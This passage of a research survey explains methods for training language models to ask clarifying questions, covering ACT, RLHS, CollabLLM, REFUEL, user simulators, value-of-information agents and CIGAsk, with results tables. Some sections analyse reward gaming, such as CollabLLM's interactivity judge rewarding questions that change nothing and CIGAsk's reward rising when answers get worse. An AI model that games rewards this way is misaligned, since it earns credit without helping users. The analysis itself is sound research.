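| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
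| Share of buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, but more than a point apart afterwards. This is good evidence that immediate ratings from real people can miss a large difference in value, although the participants were shopping to meet an assigned requirement rather than for something they wanted.

The experiment provides less evidence about ambiguity. The customer asked about the feature that mattered, so the assistant didn't have to work out what the customer meant. Each label is also still a preference between two conversations, so delaying the judgement doesn't by itself correct for counting votes.

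### Pairing a reply with the wrong action

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), which starts from conversations in which someone has already decided when to ask for clarification. The researchers record whether each assistant message in a dataset asks for clarification or answers. That message becomes the chosen reply, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that does the opposite. If the dataset's assistant asked "All medals or just gold?", the rejected reply might be "121".

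During training, the model also writes its own reply to each prompt. If it answers when it should have asked a question, or asks when it should have answered, its reply replaces the rejected one. If it makes the right choice, a user simulator continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange then replaces the chosen reply if the answer is correct, or the rejected reply if it is wrong. DPO then updates the model on these pairs.

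The continuation therefore can't change the judgment of whether the model should ask a question. If the dataset's assistant asked one, a direct answer loses without any simulation, even if it would have satisfied almost everyone making the request. The outcome matters only if the model does what the dataset's assistant did, and then it shows whether the model asked a useful question and understood the response.

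Chen and colleagues separated these effects in an experiment on PACIFIC, the benchmark of questions about financial tables. They trained Zephyr 7B, a chat model that had already been through preference training, on 50 conversations and removed parts of the method in turn. The first column gives the F1 score for choosing whether to ask a clarifying question, and the second gives the accuracy of the final answers after one.

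| | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen actions | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated continuations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation improved the answers given after a question by 7.1 points, but improved the choice of when to ask by only 0.8. Most of the improvement in that choice came from the recorded actions and from training on the model's own mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) also reported a plain DPO baseline. With 50 conversations, it scored 59.4 at deciding when to ask, which was worse than imitation. Preference training can evidently make this choice worse if the pairs don't focus on it.

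ACT helped less with choosing whether to ask a clarifying question on Abg-CoQA, a test of reading comprehension. With 250 conversations, it scored 53.3 on this choice, about the same as imitation (53.5). Its final answers were still closer to the reference answers, scoring 75.1 on a measure of similarity, compared with 66.2 for imitation.

A developer may not need people to label the actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched the human ones for 98.5% of PACIFIC's messages, and training on them worked nearly as well. But the developer still needs conversations in which the assistant asks clarifying questions at the right times. If a developer applied ACT to logs of a chatbot that almost never asks them, nearly every recorded action would be to answer, and training would reinforce that.

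The table compares the three methods.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues (RLHS) | Chen and colleagues (ACT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label compares | Clarifying questions with each other or with a direct answer | Two conversations with an assistant | A reply with one that takes the other action, or a good outcome with a bad one |
| What happens before the label | Each asker responds and gets a final answer | The customer decides and learns the result | The conversation continues if the model took the recorded action |
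| What decides the winner | The share of askers who get the expected answer | One simulated customer's preference | The recorded action, then the final answer |
| What the simulated user knows | The expected answer | The customer's requirement | A summary of the asker's goal |

Only the first method uses outcomes to choose between asking and answering, and only its simulated users know the answer itself. ACT's summary of the goal should reveal less, though it could still contain details that a real user wouldn't mention.

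### Labels from real users' next messages

Chatbot logs contain real continuations, so nobody has to simulate them. The user who replies also made the request, so they know what they meant, and they don't know the answer in advance. A reply of "I meant gold" is more reliable evidence that "121" was wrong than an outside rater's judgment.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again with a clarification, correction or other feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Jin and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite each criticised reply using the user's next message, then ran DPO with the rewrite as the chosen reply and the original as the rejected one. They also gave the model a summary of the user's preferences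 from earlier conversations. In a test with ten people, the trained model's replies beat those of the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each reply that a user had criticised, one that took the criticism into account and one written from scratch. A reward model preferred the first version 19% of the time without the criticism and 48% of the time, still less than half, when given the criticism. Showing the reward model one more message can therefore make a large difference to the label, though the criticisms may have contained new demands as well as clarifications.

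This result raises a concern about how Jin and colleagues filter their data. They discard a rewrite if it scores below the original on a reward model, which is given the conversation so far and the user's general preferences, but not the message that prompted the rewrite. Without that message, the reward model could still treat the request as "all medals" and the filter could reject "46". But they can't easily drop the filter. In one comparison, filtering with reward models raised the gain on WildChat requests from 2.5 to 23.4 points, because many rewrites followed harmful, inconsistent or poor-quality feedback.

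Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they trained on feedback. Simply rewarding replies that users praised and penalising those they criticised lowered one model's score on WildBench from 26.0 to 21.3. Part of the problem is that praise tended to follow slightly more toxic requests, and some users praised the chatbot for complying with a harmful one. *WildReward (2026)*, which describes a reward model trained on WildChat follow-ups, reports the opposite error, in which users complain about correct refusals.

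Training on versions that incorporated the criticism helped in most cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but did worse on WildBench than training on versions written from scratch. A Mistral model trained on WildChat scored 31.8 on WildBench with the versions that incorporated the criticism and 51.7 with those written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are mostly clear, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

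A similar effect could occur with ambiguous requests. Suppose 100 people ask the medals question and a chatbot tells them all "121". The 60 who wanted the total are satisfied and mostly say nothing. If half of the other 40 notice the problem, 20 of them write "I meant gold", and each correction produces a pair in which "46" beats "121". No pair favours "121". Training would then push the model towards "46", which is right for only 40% of askers. If the developer collected new logs from that model, the corrections would come from people who wanted the total, and training on them would push the model back towards "121". The model wouldn't learn from either set of logs to ask which count the user wants.

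### When the user answers a clarifying question

Next-message labels have a more direct problem with clarifying questions, because they can penalise a question that the user answers. Suppose a chatbot asks "All medals or just gold?" and the user writes "just gold". The user has supplied the missing detail, but Jin and colleagues put messages that add a clarification in the same category as complaints. Their method could therefore treat the question as an unsatisfactory reply, rewrite it as "46", and train the model to prefer that answer to the question.

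The same could happen without preference pairs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reread its own reply after seeing the user's next message. For each token, or piece of text, they compare the model's probability of writing it with and without that message:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i is the i-th token of the reply, y_<i is the part of the reply before it, and o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If "I meant gold" lowers the probability of "121" from 60% to 3%, then A_i is −3.0, so training makes "121" less likely.

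Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares different models' replies to the same instructions, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of how exactly models follow instructions. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

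None of these benchmarks tests clarifying questions, which the formula may penalize. A question is unnecessary when the user's later message, "just gold", is already in the model's context. If including that message lowered the probability of the question from 20% to 1%, the question's tokens would have a total A of −3.0, the same penalty as the wrong answer in the previous example. The model would learn to avoid asking, although asking was the only way to find out what the user meant.

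A developer could avoid this by treating "just gold" as part of the exchange and judging the question by what the user writes after seeing "46". But the user will often write nothing more. WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, and a question followed by an answer already takes two. If the user does write again, the message may be about something else. *WildReward* reports that about 86% of follow-ups expressing neither approval nor disapproval are new requests unrelated to the previous reply, so they don't show whether the user got the right number.

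## Rewards for whole conversations

Chat logs rarely show whether a clarifying question helped, but a developer can use models to simulate the rest of the conversation and then score the result. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for writing, coding and mathematics this way. The outcome labels of Zhang, Knox and Choi depend only on whether the answer after one question is right, while CollabLLM's score can apply to any reply in a conversation and also depends on how long and how engaging the conversation is.

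### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Each simulated conversation has a hidden goal g, such as a finished article that the user wants. The assistant writes a reply m to the conversation so far, h. GPT-4o-mini then plays the user, and the two models continue the conversation several times. The average score of the resulting conversations is the reply's "multiturn-aware reward":

MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R*(h, m, f | g) ]

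Here f is a possible continuation and R* is the score for a whole conversation, which has three parts:

R* = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final product with a reference, for example by checking an answer to a mathematics problem. The second part penalizes the text that the user has to read and write, with the penalty capped at 1. For 2,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.2 with the λ for articles and the full 1 with the λ for code and mathematics. An LLM judge gives the interactivity score, from 0 to 1.

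Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues looked no more than two turns ahead and sampled three continuations per reply. For the medals question, one turn is enough. The simulated asker answers "just gold", the assistant says "46", and the clarifying question gets credit for the right answer.

Counting later turns can also raise the reward for the committed answer. If the assistant says "121" and the asker replies "I meant gold", the corrected answer that follows counts in favour of "121". This is appropriate if real askers notice the mistake, but a simulated user with the goal in its prompt may notice mistakes that a person would miss. Wu and colleagues tell the simulator in its prompt that a less knowledgeable user might overlook errors, but a language model may not imitate that ignorance well.

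To create training data, they had GPT-4o play the assistant in 500 conversations per task and ranked its candidate replies at each turn. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the top-ranked replies, then continued training it with PPO. They trained another with DPO on pairs of high- and low-ranked replies, then ran more DPO on new simulations of its own replies.

The choice between PPO and DPO could matter for ambiguous requests, because each simulated conversation has only one goal. Suppose the asker wants the total in 60 conversations and the gold count in 40. With the values used earlier, and leaving out corrections and the interactivity score, PPO would learn from average rewards of 0.85 for asking and 0.60 for "121". DPO uses only which reply scored higher, so "121" would be preferred in 60 of the 100 pairs, and DPO would favor the majority's answer even though the rewards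 take later turns into account. Zhang, Knox and Choi avoid this by averaging over all the askers before they form a pair.

### How much comes from rewarding questions directly?

Wu and colleagues tested the models on writing articles and solving programming problems and difficult mathematics problems, all with simulated users. The table compares the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with online DPO. BLEU measures how closely the wording of an article matches the goal.

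| | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Articles: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: share passing tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

They summarise these results as an 18.5% improvement in task performance and a 46.3% improvement in interactivity over the best baselines. The relative figures make the task gains sound larger than they are. In mathematics, for example, a 32% improvement over the prompted model means eight more correct answers out of 200.

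The rise in interactivity is hard to interpret because training rewarded it. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a question can earn reward even if the user's answer changes nothing.

Putting the article scores into the reward formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The trained model gains about 0.05 over the original from task success, 0.05 from shorter conversations and 0.46 from interactivity, so interactivity accounts for more than 80% of the increase. Interactivity may have had less weight during training, since the preferred replies in the article training data had an average reward of only 0.31, while the formula gives 0.53 even for the original model's test scores.

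Looking ahead also helped on the article task. Wu and colleagues trained some models with look-ahead windows of one, two and three turns, and others with three kinds of immediate reward, including the full formula without look-ahead. The models trained with look-ahead did better on BLEU, conversation length and interactivity. The full formula without look-ahead also rewarded interactivity, so the interactivity reward alone can't explain the difference. But every model with look-ahead also had the interactivity score, so the experiment doesn't show whether later outcomes alone would have taught the model to ask.

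In a coding example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, even though the judge's prompt included the user's intent. Both replies scored 0 on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Adding the token penalty and interactivity put the question slightly ahead, and look-ahead put it far ahead. This matches the prediction from the argument about isolated labels, but it is only one example.

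Wu and colleagues also tested their coding-trained model on Abg-CoQA, the reading comprehension test. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model. The trained model was better at recognising when to ask, but it also asked more often when the question was already clear.

### The study with people

Each of 201 crowdworkers wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Their ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of the other two rose.

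The instructions favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before starting, participants wrote notes about what they wanted. The researchers told them not to paste in all the notes at once and to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. Everyone also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so an assistant that could finish in two couldn't show that it was faster. Someone who just wants a quick fact, such as a medal count, will probably be less patient with questions.

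The study also had no assistant trained on immediate rewards. People preferred the complete CollabLLM package to an untrained model, so the package helped, but the results don't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

### Preferences between whole conversations

CollabLLM needs a reference answer to measure task success, which many conversations don't have. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead have a judge compare two complete conversations that began with the same prompt. One of their reasons is that a rater can't easily judge a clarifying question without seeing what follows.

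Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), scores a reply by the chance that the conversation it leads to will beat one produced by the current model. Training then makes higher-scoring replies more likely. Shani and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, this converges to a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head comparison, after a penalty for drifting from the original model.

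For the medals question, that policy would still give the committed answer "121", which wins 60 to 40 against both the clarifying question and "46". Judging complete conversations removes the error of stopping too early, but the majority's preference still determines the response.

Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on simulated lessons. A small language model played a teacher who didn't know how the student liked to learn, for example through discussion or lectures. Gemini Ultra judged which of two lessons was better. With the larger of two teacher models, standard RLHF on whole lessons beat RLHF on single replies in 82% of comparisons, and a variant of MTPO beat RLHF on single replies in 95%. With the smaller model, they beat it in 55% and 72%. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, so the test measures how well the teachers learned to match its preferences.

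In one baseline, the judge compared two replies by estimating their effect on the rest of the lesson. In another, the lesson continued from each reply and the judge compared the outcomes. A teacher trained on these outcome labels beat one trained on the estimates 48.5% of the time, so seeing the continuation made no measurable difference. Shani and colleagues suggest that outcome labels become outdated as the teacher changes, because they measure how well a reply worked when the old teacher finished the lesson. Labels for a clarifying question have a similar problem if they come from a model that couldn't use the answer.

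### Two continuations from the same point

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply deserves the credit. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by returning to one turn, writing two replies and continuing the conversation from each. Everything before that turn is the same, so the difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the replies. Luck in how either conversation continues can make a single pair misleading, but the errors average out over many pairs.

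The method, REFUEL, trains the model to match these differences by minimising

( (1/η) · [ log(π(y|s) / π_t(y|s)) − log(π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s)) ] − [ r − r′ ] )²

Here s is the conversation so far, y and y′ are the two replies, and r and r′ are the scores of the finished conversations. The current model is π_t, the updated model is π, and η sets how far the update can go. The updated model then takes part in new simulated conversations, and the process repeats.

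Unlike DPO, this loss uses the size of the difference. In 60% of the medals conversations, asking scores 0.15 less than "121", and in the other 40% it scores 0.85 more. The squared error is smallest at the average difference, which is 0.25 in favour of asking. REFUEL can therefore correct for both stopping too early and counting votes, provided the simulated askers have the right mix of readings.

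Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. They compared four versions trained with the same type of update. GPT-4 judged each version's replies against the original model's on 500 test prompts, and the table shows the average win rate over five turns.

| | Earlier turns from existing data | Earlier turns from the model itself |
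|---|---|---|
| Trains only the last reply | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Trains a reply at any turn on the final score | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Looking ahead and training on the model's own conversations each added about 2.5 points. These gains are modest and, with 500 prompts, could partly be due to chance. The benefit appeared mainly in later turns. By the fifth turn, REFUEL won 58.6% of comparisons, against 55.4% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which had been far ahead on the first turn. These comparisons did not measure clarifying questions specifically.

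### Reward models that have seen only the last turn

REFUEL depends on a reward model that can score a whole conversation, and a model may not learn to do this from the usual preference data. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the final reply. Annotators take much longer to compare two separate conversations than two final replies.

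Comparing two conversations that differ only in the final answer doesn't show whether an earlier clarifying question was a good idea. Suppose that in both, the assistant asks "All medals or just gold?" and the user replies "just gold". A reward model could learn to prefer the answer "46" to "121" without learning anything about the value of asking, because the question contributes equally to both conversations.

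Li and colleagues generated pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both the user and the assistant, starting from part of an existing conversation. In the rejected conversation, a hidden prompt altered the user's instruction before the assistant saw it, so the reply fit the original instruction less well. The saved conversation contains the original instruction. They added 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 existing ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B.

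To test the reward model, the researchers used it to choose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the resulting conversations better than those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra data, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had also generated the extra data, so its biases may have influenced both training and testing.

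The new pairs also leave out replies that look unhelpful at first but lead to a better result, because the rejected assistant gives worse replies throughout. To learn the value of clarifying questions, a reward model would need pairs in which one assistant asks, the other guesses, and the conversations then turn out differently.

### Training on vague versions of real requests

The vague requests on which current models rarely asked questions come from VagueBench, a benchmark that Zhang, Bao and colleagues built from 4,930 complete requests. The average request states 1.4 goals and 4.6 details. The researchers removed some of these, so they know exactly what a model would have to ask about. A simulated user reveals a missing item only when a question matches it, and otherwise gives an uninformative reply.

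Their training method, DialogGRPO, explores possible conversations in advance. At each point, a strong model that can see the missing items proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. Different orders of questions that uncover the same items lead to the same point on a map of possible conversations. Each complete path through the map gets the score

coverage of the full request − λ · number of questions

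A question's look-ahead value is the average score of the sampled paths that follow it, and the question gets a bonus for the items it uncovers immediately. The model is trained without access to the missing items and learns to favour questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point. No simulator has to run during training.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B. Coverage is an F1 score that penalises both omissions and unsupported assumptions in the final answer.

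| | Untrained | Imitating the best paths | DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked when the task was unclear | 1.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Asked when details were also missing | 2.0% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Asked when the request was complete | 1.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Coverage when details were also missing | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The trained model asked far more questions about vague requests without asking many about complete ones, which prompting had failed to achieve. Most of the improvement came from imitation, but removing look-ahead from DialogGRPO still reduced coverage from 0.67 to 0.60.

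The skill carried over less well to ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, the trained Qwen model asked about 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%, and a Gemma model trained in the same way asked about 34.4%. Their F1 scores for deciding when to ask imply that only about 68% and 64% of their questions, respectively, concerned ambiguous requests. Roughly 60% of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous, so choosing at random would do almost as well. The models may have learned to recognise visibly incomplete requests, such as "Help me work on this article", rather than questions like the medals one, which look complete.

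Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is unusually cooperative. They regard their results as an upper bound for conversations with real people, because real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators completed the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The researchers combined measures of behaviour, success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

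The simulators tended to give complete information early. For example, a simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a real customer would just ask for help with a return. Simulators were also more uniform and polite than people. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%.

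These differences could bias training in either direction. A simulator that gives every detail at the start makes clarifying questions seem unnecessary. One that starts with a vague request and then answers every question fully, as in CollabLLM and VagueBench, makes questions seem more useful than they would be with an impatient person. The value of a question depends on what the user leaves out, whether they answer and whether they would have noticed a wrong guess, so a developer can't correct for this bias just by making the simulator more or less friendly.

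The scoring can be unrealistic too. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on seeming human and on being worth using again. A judge's interactivity score could similarly overstate how much people enjoy being questioned.

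*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real WildChat users. It sorted conversations into 500 groups by how the user made requests, supplied context and responded, then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups. Two sets of real users differed by 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing, where 0 means no difference. The best simulators differed from real users by 0.25 and 0.41, and the one with the best writing score had trained on overlapping data. Larger models weren't consistently more realistic.

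Adding more instructions doesn't reliably improve a simulator. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a study of clarification in software projects, bases its simulator's personas on records of real interactions, because a simulator can answer consistently with the user's requirements and still be unrealistic.

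### What the simulator does to the trained model

An unrealistic simulator might still be good enough for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulators, using the same judges for the reward each time. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' WildChat messages.

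In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. The first assistant had earned higher rewards in its own simulated conversations, but the improvement disappeared with real users.

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Making the role-playing more realistic with varied personas raised this to 61.3%, and using the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4%. The difference between basic role-playing and fine-tuning was largest for creative writing and was not significant for mathematics or coding. A larger simulator model helped with fine-tuning but gave no clear benefit with role-playing.

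CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, yet people preferred the trained model. Unlike the other study, CollabLLM had reference answers and an explicit reward for interactivity, and it instructed participants to engage with the assistant's questions. Any of these differences could explain the result. If the interactivity reward was responsible, the simulated continuations may have contributed less to the human results than the simulated tests suggest. Repeating the CollabLLM study with a simulator trained on real users, with and without the interactivity reward, would help separate these explanations.

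A fine-tuned simulator can also supply the reward. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators on WildChat to write a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each new message. Assistants trained on these ratings were about as good as those trained with a separate judge, and the reinforcement learning took less than half the compute. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred the ratings used to train the simulators from what users wrote. It labelled 84.6% of the reactions neutral, so most messages gave little direct evidence of satisfaction.

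WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT models, and GPT-4 rarely asked clarifying questions in the tests described earlier. A simulator fine-tuned on WildChat will therefore have few examples of how people respond to questions like "All medals or just gold?" It may be realistic in ordinary conversation but poorly predict whether people answer a clarifying question, ignore it or leave.

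## Rewards for the information a question brings in

A reward for a whole conversation reflects the value of a clarifying question only through everything that happens after it. A developer can instead score the question itself by how much the user's answer improves the model's next reply. Decision theorists developed a measure of this kind, called the value of information, in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

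### What a question is worth

Suppose a model believes there is a 60% chance that the asker wants all medals and a 40% chance that they want only gold. Given that belief, one reply has the highest expected value. A question is useful if the response lets the model choose a better one:

value of information = (average value of the best reply after the response) − (value of the best reply now)

The average covers every reply the user might give. The model should ask if the value of information exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise answer. With the earlier numbers, the value of information is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, or 0.25 after subtracting the penalty.

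A question is useless if the model would give the same reply whatever the user answered. Suppose the model asks whether the medal count is for a quiz or a school essay, and the two are equally likely. The answer removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the user, a reduction researchers call information gain, but the model would still say "121". Asking "All medals or just gold?" gains slightly less, 0.97 bits, so a model that only maximised information gain would ask about the quiz instead.

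The value of a question also depends on how many points a correct answer earns. Dong and colleagues made a correct guess worth 1 point in an animal guessing game and 10 in a medical diagnosis task. If a correct medal count were worth 10 points and the penalty for asking were still 0.1, the model should ask unless at least 94% of users mean the same thing, compared with 85% before.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a classic result that free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision, because a model can always ignore a response that doesn't help. But this assumes that the model updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best reply. In the medals example, the model mishandles 5% of responses, so if 97% of askers meant all medals, asking even a free question would make its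 replies slightly worse on average.

### An agent that decides during the conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent, REVOIR, that estimates these values during a conversation, without extra training. For ambiguous factual questions, a language model proposes five readings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five possible clarifying questions, simulates the user's answer to each under every reading, and rates the replies it would give next. The agent asks the best question if that question's value, minus a penalty for long messages, is higher than the value of replying now.

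If users can correct a reply, the agent also counts the benefit of a correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely reading, or 40% for the medals question. This effectively assumes that all users whose question is misread notice the mistake, so with the earlier values the agent would answer "121" instead of asking.

In tests on AmbigQA questions, GPT-4o-mini played the user. With Llama-3.1-8B and the tightest limits on message length, REVOIR asked 1.94 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct its answers, REVOIR asked 1.00 and received 1.25 corrections. The same Llama model, prompted to reason before acting, asked 4.45 questions when corrections were possible and 3.80 when they were not. With corrections, its answers were about as good as REVOIR's (0.568 out of 1 against 0.564), so REVOIR's advantage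 was mainly that it needed fewer turns.

The researchers also ran a small study comparing the simulated user's verdicts with people's. Nine annotators from their university read finished conversations, and the researchers analyzed eight of the nine sets of responses. The annotators knew what the user had meant but not the correct answer, and judged whether the final reply would have satisfied the user. Their verdict matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. They agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections.

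In six of the disagreements, people accepted a reply that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning, while the simulator rejected it. This is a problem for the argument that askers can simply correct a wrong guess, because these people missed the conflict even though they had just read the intended meaning. The sample is too small to estimate how often real users would miss such mistakes.

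The annotators also compared pairs of answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and in 41 of the other 57 they preferred the answer that the LLM judge had scored higher. The judge's scores therefore reflected some of what people value, but they didn't penalise length. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly with long lists than the agents that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named the actors from several versions of the film. That answer covers most interpretations of the question, but some people would find it tiresome.

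### The likelihood of a good reply

REVOIR makes many model calls at every turn. Training can teach a model to ask useful questions without these repeated calls. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential way to score questions for such training.

They combined everyday requests, such as one for a book recommendation, with invented personas. GPT-4 saw both and wrote a personalised "gold" reply. A small model, Mistral 7B, then saw only the request and asked up to three questions, while another model answered as the persona. The score of a conversation s about a task t is

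log P_base(g | t, s)

where g is the gold reply and P_base is the probability that the original Mistral model gives it. If the asker is a vegetarian and the gold reply is a vegetarian recipe, a question about diet should make that recipe more likely. The researchers generated ten conversations for each pair of task and persona, trained Mistral on the best one, and repeated the process.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's in 72% of cases. Better questions explain only part of this. When the original model wrote all the final replies, using the trained model's questions instead of its own raised the win rate to at most 57%. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model learning to use the persona's answers.

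The likelihood of the gold reply also rose when a different persona answered the questions, though it stayed much lower than with the right persona. Some replies are useful for almost any asker, so a higher likelihood doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned what this asker wants.

Training only on the questions made the model keep asking and lose its ability to answer. Andukuri and colleagues prevented this by also training it on its own final replies. When they used GPT-4's gold replies instead, the model learned to invent preferences the persona had never mentioned, because GPT-4 had seen the whole persona when it wrote those replies. Since every training conversation included a question and asking wasn't penalized, the method couldn't teach the model when to answer immediately.

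### CIGAsk

CIGAsk, from September 2026, rewards useful questions and also trains the model to decide when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score each question by comparing two versions of the same conversation, one with the asker's response and one without it:

IG = log P_ref(y* | conversation with the response) − log P_ref(y* | conversation without the response)

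Here y* is the correct answer and P_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the model assigns to it. Suppose the asker wants the gold count, and the frozen model gives "46" a probability of 40% before the asker's reply and 95% after the reply "just gold". The log-ratio is ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.87. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.26. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" might get the reply "I want to know how many medals they won". If the probability of "46" stays at 40%, the reward is zero.

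The researchers limit the log-ratio to between −0.5 and 2, so one response can add at most 0.6 to the reward or subtract at most 0.15. The question appears in both versions of the conversation, so a model can't earn the reward just by mentioning the answer in its question, because that would raise both probabilities.

Li and colleagues freeze the scoring model because the reward would otherwise change during training. If training raised the model's probability of "46" without the response from 40% to 80%, the same response would earn a log-ratio of only 0.17. The reward would rise if the model got worse at answering without the response, even if its questions hadn't improved. When the researchers scored with the current model instead of the frozen one, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%, and the F1 score of its answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

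The log-ratio doesn't determine when to ask. If the asker wants all medals and the response raises "121" from 60% to 95%, the question earns a log-ratio of 0.46, although the model would have said "121" anyway. It also has no value for a reply that contains no question. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus based on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
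|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

Training compares five attempts at each request. The bonus favours asking, because an attempt that asks a question about an ambiguous request gains 0.6 over one that doesn't, while an attempt that answers a clear request directly gains only 0.3. The last part of the reward measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

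### What the two rewards contribute

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and PACIFIC's questions about financial tables. GPT-4o played the asker, who knew the intended question but not the answer, and was instructed not to reveal figures from the table. This reduces the risk that the asker gives hints, a problem that affected outcome labels based on matching answers.

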